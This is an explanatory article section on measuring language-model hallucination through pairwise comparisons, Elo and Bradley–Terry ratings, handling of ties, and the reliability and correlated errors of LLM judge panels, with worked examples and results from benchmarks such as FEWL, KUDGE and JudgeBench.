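| A's hallucination rate | B's hallucination rate | r | s | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 60% | 70% | 1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | any | 0.6 | 58.2% |
| 15% | 5% | 1 | 0.6 | about 53% |

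This gets worse as systems improve, because more pairs contain two truthful answers. With hallucination rates of 2% and 4%, the difference in truthfulness moves the win rate by at most one percentage point, while the same stylistic preference moves it by more than nine. Assuming a single r is also optimistic, because a judge that prefers A's style, such as its length, will probably penalize A's errors less than B's.

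Changing the judge can therefore change a win rate substantially even when the systems stay the same. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) cites a case from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in which a version of Gemini ranked second with a win rate of 79.0% under one judge and eighth with 49.1% under another. Arena-Hard isn't a test of truthfulness, but how often Gemini hallucinated can't have depended on which judge read its answers.

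### Ratings for many systems

With more than two systems, testers usually convert the comparisons into ratings. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in *FactArena*, a test of how well models check facts. Each of 16 models broke a complex claim into parts, summarised evidence and reached a verdict with a justification. A panel of language models then compared the work of two models at a time. The judges' guidelines for justifications covered helpfulness, informativeness, soundness and readability, so a model could win for reasons other than truth.

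One common way to turn such choices into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, although Ernst Zermelo had published the idea in 1929. It gives each system i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The Elo system, familiar from chess, uses the same curve on another scale but updates the ratings after every comparison:

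P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − P)

R is a rating, K sets the size of the step, P is the predicted chance that A wins, and S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss). Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so Lin and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their results.

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

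Both formulas contain only differences between ratings. If a leaderboard added 200 points to every rating, every predicted win rate would stay the same. The starting value of 1500 is a convention. Two systems that hallucinate on 5% and 15% of questions will therefore have the same 35-point gap as two that hallucinate on 60% and 70%, assuming a perfect judge with no stylistic preference. Adding more systems doesn't fix this, because each new result also depends only on a difference in ratings.

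A given rating gap doesn't always correspond to the same gap in hallucination rate either. If three systems have hallucination rates of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the judge is the same ideal one, the win-rate formula gives each system a 75% win rate against the next and the best a 100% win rate against the worst. A 75% win rate is odds of three to one. A Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds across the two steps, which gives the best system odds of nine to one against the worst, or a 90% win rate. No set of strengths fits all three results. The misfit is small for systems with similar hallucination rates.

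Even the differences between ratings depend on the judge. Kargi and Salinas compared ratings from eight judge models with ratings from human votes, for 55 systems. The judges put the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings differed from the human ones by 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points on average. In the ideal case above, a difference of ten percentage points in hallucination rate corresponded to only 35 Elo points.

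The judges generally exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak systems. Kargi and Salinas think this is most likely because a narrow win, such as 9 to 8, counts as much as a wide one, such as 8 to 2. When they replaced wins and losses with probabilities based on the score difference, the average error fell to 17.9 points. This correction brings a rating closer to human preference, but not necessarily closer to a hallucination rate, because human voters also choose answers for reasons other than truth.

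### What ties and "both are bad" votes do

An ideal judge of truthfulness would declare a tie whenever both answers were truthful or both were hallucinated. One common method, described in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), counts a tie as half a win for each side. With an ideal judge and this method, s is exactly 0.5 and the style term drops out of the win-rate formula. Allowing ties is therefore a good idea for estimating the difference between two hallucination rates.

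The half-win matters. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* contains an example with three models and two questions, in which each model has a known chance of giving the preferred answer. Its purpose is to show how randomness in the answers can affect rankings, but it works just as well here if "preferred" means "truthful":

| | Truthful on question 1 | Truthful on question 2 | Hallucination rate | Average win rate if ties earn nothing |
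|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 31% | 15.7% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 30.5% | 16.2% |

Model 1 hallucinates least but finishes last. It always gives the truthful answer to question 2, but the other models usually do too, and the resulting ties add nothing to its score. If each tie counts as half a win, the order becomes model 1, model 3, model 2, which is also their order from lowest to highest hallucination rate.

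Allowing ties still doesn't show how often the systems hallucinate. Suppose A and B hallucinate independently on 30% and 40% of questions, and a perfect judge declares a tie when both answers are truthful or both are hallucinated. A wins 28% of the comparisons, B wins 18%, and 54% are ties. The results are the same if the rates are 60% and 70%. Most of the ties are between truthful answers in the first case and between hallucinated ones in the second, but the judge records both kinds simply as ties.

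Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, has a fourth button for "both are bad". If a perfect judge used this button exactly when both answers were hallucinated, A's hallucination rate would be B's wins plus the "both are bad" votes. That is 18% + 12% = 30% in the first case and 18% + 42% = 60% in the second. The extra button solves the problem only because the judge no longer just ranks the answers but also judges each one against a separate standard, which can shift.

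Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that Chatbot Arena's human voters became pickier over time. They studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The rise also appeared when the same voters judged the same pair more than a month apart. Among 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

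Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes were 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning. Treating "both are bad" votes as a failure rate would hide that improvement. Voters can also call an answer bad because it is dull or unhelpful, so the votes don't measure hallucination alone. A judge model that stays the same shouldn't become stricter over time as people did, but switching to a new judge could suddenly change the standard.

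Ties made up 30–40% of the comparisons in three sets of human votes that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Elo treats a tie as evidence that two systems are equally good and moves their ratings closer together. In these votes, however, ties had little to do with how close the ratings were. They were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. Two chatbots may well tie on an easy, objective question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" even if one is far better on difficult questions.

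Tang and colleagues found that leaving draws out of the rating updates improved predictions of later results by 0.5–3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though those results included draws. Ameli and colleagues instead let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair. Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry, which assume that ties become more likely as two systems' strengths get closer, had errors of more than 10% on Chatbot Arena's ties. Ameli and colleagues' change made the errors about a hundred times smaller.

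Ignoring ties can make a method better at predicting winners but worse at estimating the difference in hallucination rates. With a perfect judge and independent errors, a system that hallucinates on 5% of questions wins 77% of its untied comparisons against one that hallucinates on 15%. A system at 60% wins only 61% against one at 70%, although the gap is ten percentage points in both cases.

### Choices that go round in circles

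A judge may prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. No set of strengths can reproduce such circular preferences, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) compares to rock–paper–scissors.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such inconsistencies in four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo made inconsistent choices on 4–8% of the instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21–23%. Both judges are old, so current ones may well be more consistent.

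Averaging over many instructions hid most of this. GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates among 20 models contained no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as long as it judged each pair in both orders. But the ranking still depended on which model the others were compared against. Xu and colleagues then compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. This took many more comparisons and modestly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

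If a judge is supposed to choose the truthful answer in each pair, its choices among three answers to the same question can form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) only if all three are truthful, all three are false, or the judge made a mistake. If just one answer is truthful, it should beat the other two, and if two are truthful, the false one should lose to both, so a judge that makes no mistakes can't produce a circle in either case.

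This check needs no labels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the old idea of counting circles to Kendall and Smith, who used the count to test the reliability of judges. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always chose the longer answer would produce no circles, whatever the answers claimed.

### Recognising the truth and writing it

Some tests use the same kind of choice to measure how truthful the choosing model is. The best known are TruthfulQA's MC1 and MC2, which are calculated from the probabilities a model gives to prewritten answers. Researchers often use these scores to measure progress in reducing hallucination. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), for example, focuses on MC1 because it makes methods easier to compare.

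When models write their own answers to the questions in *TruthfulQA*, the score is the percentage of answers that a person judges true. That percentage is much closer to a hallucination rate.

A multiple-choice score also depends on the number of options. When DeepMind tested its Gopher model for *Scaling Language Models* (2021), MC1 questions had between 2 and 13 options, and random guessing would have scored 22.6%. In the newer version with two options, guessing scores 50%. Reducing the number of options can therefore raise a model's score without changing the model or what it writes when a user asks it a question.

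MC2 measures how a model's probability is split between the listed true and false answers, but not how likely the model is to write any of them. Suppose a model gives the true options a combined probability of 0.003 and the false ones 0.002. Its MC2 score is 0.003 divided by 0.005, or 0.6, even though it would write something else 99.5% of the time. Those other answers could be true answers in different words or a falsehood the designers never thought of, and the score would be the same.

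Sun's experiments with *CHAIR* show the difference between choosing an answer and writing one. *CHAIR* uses a small classifier to rerank the options based on how each option's score develops through the layers of a model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MC1 rose from 0.41 to 0.51. The model was unmodified, so it would hallucinate as often as before if a user asked it the same questions directly. The experiment suggests that the model contained useful information that its ordinary ranking didn't use. To reduce hallucinations in written answers, a developer would still have to generate several candidates and let the classifier choose, and at least one candidate would have to be truthful.

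*Beyond Probabilities* (2024) offers more direct evidence that the two abilities differ. It compared multiple-choice results with free-text answers on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and concluded that performance in one format didn't reflect performance in the other. Its models are old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the reasons for expecting one remain. A model that can't recall Nauru as the smallest country of at least one square mile may recognise the name in a list. A model that would sensibly write "I am not sure" has no such option in MC1. A model can also get the main point right in a long written answer and then add a false date, which it can't do when choosing a short option.

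A model can be much better at recognising a correct answer than at writing one. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, the model answered the hard question ten times and was right once. If the same model always chose its correct answer when shown it beside any of the wrong ones, it would have a pair accuracy of 100% on that question but a hallucination rate of 90%.

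## Can judges rank answers for truth when nobody knows the right answer?

When testers collect answers from real chatbots instead of constructing the pairs themselves, they usually don't know which answer is truthful, so they can't check the judge's choices against an answer key. Some researchers try to use agreement instead. They trust an answer more if other models give a similar one, and trust a judge more if its choices fit a ranking that other judges support. Both methods assume that when models agree, it is usually because they are right.

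### Reference answers from other models

An early method of this kind is FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. It scores one answer at a time, and the tester then ranks answers or systems by their scores. To score an answer y to a question x, the tester follows these steps:

1. Several reference models answer x.
2. A model writes deliberately wrong answers to x (the published prompt asks for 25), each with a corrected version, like the pair about watermelon seeds.
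3. A program compares each reference model's answer with all of these. The model's expertise score, r, is its highest similarity to a corrected answer minus its highest similarity to a wrong one.
4. The program turns the expertise scores into weights that add up to 1: λ_i = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_k).
5. It finds questions similar to x and collects the reference models' answers to those too.
6. It gives y points for resembling the weighted answers to x, and takes points away for resembling the answers to the similar questions.

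The deduction in step 6 is a "laziness penalty", meant to catch superficial knowledge. "Red, green and blue" is right for the primary colours of a screen, but a model that also gives it for traditional painting is probably repeating something it associates with the topic. Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as lowering trust in the reference model, but their formula compares the neighbouring answers with y. "Sydney" would lose points as the capital of Australia if a reference model had named Sydney as the largest city. But the correct answer "Paris" would also lose points as the capital of France, because Paris is also the largest city. Wei and colleagues checked TruthfulQA for this problem and found that the right answer to one question was usually wrong for neighbouring questions.

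If similarity runs from 0 to 1, r stays between −1 and 1, so the best reference model gets at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the worst. Eight models that repeat the same falsehood can therefore outweigh one that answers correctly.

Wei and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test whether FEWL could rank whole models. Five models answered 737 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer, two misleading ones, "None of the above" and "I don't know". FEWL put the models in the right order:

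| Model | Accuracy | FEWL score |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 30.0% | 0.0401 |
| Flan-Alpaca-large | 25.6% | 0.0295 |
| Flan-Alpaca-base | 25.1% | 0.0211 |
| Flan-T5-large | 24.2% | 0.0202 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 19.5% | −0.0027 |

Random scores would match the order of five models only once in 120 attempts. But guessing gives 20% accuracy on these questions, so none of the models did well, and the two Flan-Alpaca models were only about four questions apart. The reference models, listed with the results as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA, were far more accurate, at 51%, 83% and 89%. Someone ranking the best current models has no more accurate models to use as references.

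FEWL did less well on pairs of written answers. With GPT-4 as the reference model, it picked the better of two models' answers 59–65% of the time, compared with 58–61% without the penalty and 50% for guessing. The "better" answer was the one whose wording was closer to TruthfulQA's correct answers than to its incorrect ones; humans did not label each answer.

On HaluEval, FEWL preferred the truthful answer 98% of the time, and a version with no weights or penalty did so 94% of the time. HaluEval's false answers are much longer than its true ones, which may explain why both scores were so high. On CHALE, another set of questions, FEWL with GPT-4 preferred the truthful answer to a false and uninformative one in 73.2% of cases. Equal weights gave 69.9%, and weights calculated from the true labels gave 73.5%, so estimating weights without labels worked almost as well as using the labels. However,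 Wei and colleagues got all the reference answers in that test by asking one model for several different answers, so the test doesn't show whether FEWL can distinguish a knowledgeable model from an ignorant one.

Wei and colleagues also prove that FEWL gives its highest average score to the best model, meaning the one that would score highest against gold-standard answers. The proof needs three assumptions:

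- A reference model's expertise is the same on every question.
- The reference models and the tested models draw on the same set of possible answers.
- Once we know the best model's answer, a reference model's answer tells us nothing more about the tested model's answer.

The assumption of constant expertise fits poorly with a method that calculates new weights for each question because models have different areas of expertise. Wei and colleagues defend it as reasonable within a narrow subject. The assumption about what the answers reveal is a more serious problem because it rules out shared misconceptions. If a reference model and a tested model have learned the same falsehood, FEWL will reward it. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only which model ranks first, not the order of the others or how often any model hallucinates.

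### Estimating how reliable each judge is

A tester can instead ask several judges to choose between answers and estimate from the choices how much weight each judge deserves. The basic Bradley–Terry model treats all judges alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γ_k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(θ_i − θ_j)))

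A judge with a large γ consistently picks the stronger system, even when the two systems' strengths, θ, are similar. A judge with a γ near 0 chooses almost at random, so its choices hardly affect the ranking.

Suppose one judge prefers system A to system B 88% of the time and another does so 62% of the time. The logarithms of these odds are about 2 and 0.5. The same gap in strength between A and B can explain both results if the first judge's γ is four times the second's. The data determine only this ratio, because doubling every γ and halving every gap gives the same predictions. Xu and colleagues therefore require the logarithms of the γ values to add up to 0, which makes the γ values 2 and 0.5 here, and also require the strengths to add up to 0. At least two systems must differ in strength, or a sensitive judge would have no difference to detect.

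None of this checks whether the answers are true. Suppose A writes short, true answers and B writes long, false ones. Two judges prefer longer answers and choose B 88% of the time, while a third checks the facts and chooses A 88% of the time. Because γ can't be negative, the best fit ranks B above A and gives the fact-checker a γ close to 0. Xu and colleagues warn that γ should be read as sensitivity to the ranking the model has learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness".

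The main comparison with people used 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena and ten judge models. Weighting the judges gave a rank correlation of 0.9955 with human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. With 20 chatbots, swapping three pairs of neighbours in the human ranking would give the higher figure. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although its estimated strength (0.728) was almost the same as Claude-v1's (0.725) and their confidence intervals were nearly identical.

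This was a test of general quality, because the voters chose the answers they preferred. Xu and colleagues also compared their scores with ratings from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. Stronger systems had higher ratings on all four. A system that is better overall would probably do well on every scale, so this doesn't show that the judges were responding to truth.

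### A test that includes factual support

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same parameter, but inverted. Its model, BT-σ, divides the gap between two texts' scores by a number σ_k for each judge, so a smaller σ_k means a more sensitive judge. The model uses the probability a judge assigns to each choice, not just the choice. Comparing these probabilities across several judges shows which ones respond more strongly to the same gaps, whereas with one judge σ would only rescale the scores.

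BT-σ ranks texts written for the same input, which is closer to comparing answers to one question than ranking chatbots across many. The main test used SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, with human ratings of four aspects. One of these, consistency, concerns whether the article supports the facts in the summary, so it is close to reference faithfulness. Eight small open models served as judges. The results are rank correlations with the human ratings:

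| Aspect | Average of judges' probabilities | Bradley–Terry, equal judges | BT-σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.574 |
| Consistency | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| Fluency | 0.362 | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| Relevance | 0.501 | 0.531 | 0.542 |

Estimating each judge's sensitivity helped with coherence but not with consistency. Across all four aspects, BT-σ had an average correlation of 0.505, while the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, had 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But without labels, a tester wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge.

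The estimated sensitivities give some indication of which judges to trust. They correlated with how well each judge matched human judgments at 0.72 overall, but at only 0.54 for consistency, the lowest of the four aspects. They correlated more strongly, at about 0.90, with how rarely a judge's choices formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge without such cycles can still be wrong, so this is only indirect evidence of accuracy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that BT-σ can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

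On Topical-Chat, judges compared dialogue responses for coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness, so the test measured general quality. BT-σ beat the equal-judge model on three of these four aspects.

### When an expert disagrees with the majority

A single sensitivity can't describe a judge that is reliable about some things and unreliable about others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a second term to the judge-aware model:

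log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + u_k · (v_i − v_j)

μ is the consensus strength of each system. The second term describes consistent disagreement, where v represents features of the systems and u represents how much each judge likes those features. To separate the two terms, Yu and colleagues define the consensus as the average of the strengths that individual judges assign. The disagreements must cancel out across judges and be uncorrelated with the consensus, and the average γ must be 1. Each judge also needs enough linked comparisons to place all the systems on one scale.

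Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a coding problem. A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert prefers A to B, while two general-purpose judges prefer B to A. If each judge contributes equally, A wins only 31% of comparisons with B, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The extended model still puts B first in the consensus, but it shows separately that the expert disagrees. A tester can then investigate the disagreement, although the model doesn't identify which judge is the expert.

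In a simulation, six judges were reliable about mathematics and three about coding. The extended model recovered the intended ranking in 48 of 50 runs. A model with sensitivities alone recovered it in 35, and one that treated all judges alike recovered it in none.

The main tests on real data measured general preference. On Chatbot Arena, the model predicted 65% of choices it hadn't seen, compared with 58% for the version with sensitivities alone. But predicting judges' choices better doesn't necessarily mean getting closer to the truth, and these tests didn't use a separate human ranking as the standard.

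Yu and colleagues also added a biased source that favoured a fixed group of systems and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. They then compared each ranking with the one from before the source was added. The correlations for the extended model were 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench, 0.62 on UltraFeedback and −0.33 on a private dataset. The version with sensitivities alone did worse on the three public sets (0.06, −0.12 and −0.27) and about the same on the private one. Modelling disagreement gave some protection, but a large enough bias still distorted the ranking.

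### Requiring judges to agree

Braun and Forell (2025), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, use agreement more directly. A language model read the abstracts of an expert's papers and wrote several profiles of the expert's skills. Five judge models then compared pairs of profiles in both orders. If enough of the judgments agreed, the preferred profile won and its Elo rating rose. Otherwise the comparison was a draw. Another version updated the ratings after every individual judgment, without requiring agreement.

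Twenty experts ranked the profiles of their own work. The average rank correlations with the experts were:

| Agreement required | All five judges | Llama 3.1 8B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| No threshold | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Stricter agreement made the panel's ranking less like the experts', probably because it turned useful majorities into draws. The highest figure came from one small model on its own, so the study gives little reason to think the panel added anything. The differences are also uncertain, because all the reported p-values were 0.1 or higher. The experts judged each profile's quality and relevance, not its truthfulness, although a profile that invented a skill would presumably have ranked low.

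### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose three judges each pick the truthful answer 80% of the time and make their errors independently. At least two are right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, so a majority vote is right more often than any one judge. All three agree in 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose the judges always make the same errors. They agree every time and are right 80% of the time, which is no better than using one judge. Agreement has risen from 52% to 100%, but a unanimous verdict is now much less likely to be right. A tester who sees only the votes could easily think the panel had become more reliable.

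Real judges fall between these extremes. Researchers often describe a panel by its effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have fooled them all. The judges tended to see contradictions that weren't there. "Contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the errors on items that all nine got wrong.

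We can apply that correlation to the three judges. One simple way to produce it is for all three to share a single verdict on 39% of questions and judge independently on the rest:

| How the judges err | All three agree | Right when all agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 98.5% | 89.6% |
| With a correlation of 0.39 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Always together | 100% | 80% | 80% |

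The majority is still better than a single judge, but about one unanimous verdict in eight is wrong, instead of one in 65.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with ten open-weight judges. Even when all ten agreed, their votes provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. The paper's experiments included pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, and treating the votes on those pairs as independent could change the statistical conclusion.

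### Do more varied panels solve the problem?

An obvious response is to choose judges from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shopping, supports this. Its panel had 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Errors were less correlated between judges from different model families (0.34 on average) than between judges from the same family (0.53). The panel also outperformed every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

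As the number of judges grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.53 is worth at most 1.9 independent judges, however large it is, and one with a correlation of 0.34 is worth at most 2.9. Variety therefore helps more than adding similar judges, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

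Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It measured how often both models chose the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. In four illustrative pairs, this rate ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. A tester could try to build a panel from models that share few errors, but identifying them requires questions with known answers, and the result may not carry over to another subject.

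*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a panel is usefully diverse. Douven also argues that a crowd's success depends on who is in it and how we combine their judgments, and cites a study in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The study used only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

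Models from different companies can make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from judging because an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once. Even so, choosing models from three developers didn't make their errors independent.

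Better models won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. A panel of more accurate judges may still be right more often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice because fewer judges will disagree with them.

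Errors that judges share may do little harm to a ranking of systems if they affect every system equally, but they do more harm when one of the systems shares them too. For example, if three judges and system A all learned the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judges will unanimously prefer A's answer to that of a system that correctly answers "Canberra".

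## How often does a judge pick the truthful answer?

The errors that judges share would matter less if judges rarely made errors. To measure how often a single judge picks the truthful answer, testers need pairs whose right answer they know independently of the judge. Ballı's repaired Turkish pairs are among the easier ones, and GLM chose the true answer in 99% of them. Judges have done far worse on harder pairs.

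### Good answers and true answers

Results on KUDGE, a benchmark of questions about Korean culture and knowledge, show how much the choice of pairs matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had people score answers from 31 models on a scale of 1 to 5 for overall quality, not truthfulness. They then paired answers that scored above 3 with answers that scored 2 or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the higher-scoring answer in 89.1% of these pairs and GPT-4o in 87.8%.

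To build a test of truthfulness, Son and colleagues started with 106 answers that people had scored above 4. They set aside 18 for which a factual error would make no sense, such as invented stories, and had a person plant an error in each of the other 88. Three reviewers then checked the altered answers, and Son and colleagues discarded 34 because the reviewers could not identify the error. That left 54 pairs, each with an original answer and its altered version. Because of the discards, the set probably lacks the subtlest errors.

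On these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original 37 times (68.5%) and GPT-4o chose it 36 times (66.7%), a difference of one pair. Because there are so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's score is wide, from about 55% to 79%.

Son and colleagues also tested reward models, which are models trained to score answers numerically. FsfairX-RM-8B chose the better answer in 90.2% of the ordinary pairs, more often than Claude, but chose the truthful one in only 38.9% of the pairs with planted errors. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise true answers.

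### The right choice for the wrong reason

Son and colleagues also read the judges' explanations:

| Out of 54 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the truthful answer in the pair | 37 | 36 |
| Named the actual error in the pair | 32 | 26 |
| Invented a reason for preferring one answer | 16 | 13 |
| Named the actual error when shown the false answer alone | 9 | 9 |

At least five of Claude's correct choices and ten of GPT-4o's came without the judge naming the actual error. We can describe this with a simple formula. Let d be the share of pairs in which the judge finds the error, and suppose it then always chooses correctly. In the other pairs, it chooses correctly with probability g. Then

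pair accuracy = d + (1 − d) × g

A judge that finds no errors and guesses every time has a d of 0 and a g of 0.5, so it scores 50%. If Claude had guessed like this whenever it missed the error, its score of 68.5% would mean it found the error in 37% of pairs. It actually named the error in 59%, so by this formula it chose correctly in only 5 of the remaining 22 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

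So the same pair accuracy can come from a judge that finds 37% of errors and one that finds 59%. The difference matters if the tester plans to use the judge on other answers. An ability to find errors should carry over to similar material, but g can change completely. On a set where the true answers are shorter, a judge that prefers short answers could have a g close to 1 without finding any errors. Reading a sample of the judge's explanations takes little effort and may reveal such a preference, although the stated reason isn't necessarily what determined the choice.

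### Hard questions with known answers

*JudgeBench* avoids planted errors by using a model's own mistakes on questions with known answers. The questions test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Those on knowledge come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions in 14 subjects. The construction works as follows:

1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. The question set's own automatic checker marks each answer as correct or incorrect.
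3. GPT-4o-mini marks the answers again, and the testers drop any on which it disagrees with the checker. These disagreements turned out to be about formatting.
4. The testers keep only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.
5. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

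Since one model writes both answers, a judge can't do well just by preferring one model's style. The pairs should also be hard to judge, because a model that gives both right and wrong answers to a question will probably struggle to tell them apart.

The criterion is whether the final answer is correct. This is narrower than factual correctness as defined earlier, because a response could reach the right result through a false statement and still count as the correct one.

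The judge gets a point only if it chooses the correct answer in both orders, or chooses it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that flips a coin each time would therefore score 25%, not the 50% that *JudgeBench* describes as random guessing. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0%, and one that consistently followed some irrelevant preference could still score 50%.

In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. The lower score is twice what coin flips would give under the scoring rule, although *JudgeBench* calls it no better than guessing. The rule also makes these scores hard to compare with ordinary pair accuracy. If we ignore ties, GPT-4o could have scored 56.6% by choosing correctly in anywhere from 57% to 78% of single presentations. It would reach 78% if it chose correctly in one of the two presentations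 of every pair it failed.

The table shows results with the more elaborate prompt, including two models released in early 2025:

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
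| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between subjects is still useful for understanding hallucination. By early 2025, o3-mini made no mistakes on the coding pairs but failed on about a third of the knowledge pairs, which are the closest to ordinary factual questions.

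*JudgeBench* repeated the process with 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see how much the pairs depend on the model that wrote them. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly below its 56.6% on its own. Claude's pairs were generally harder, but its large drop also reflects how the testers chose the questions, because they kept only those Claude answered inconsistently. A model may therefore score unusually low when it judges pairs it wrote.

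### Choosing one answer out of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test with 475 questions, most of them taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. The errors are often deep inside long answers. For example, one answer about cricket includes the false claim that each team in a Test match plays at least four innings.

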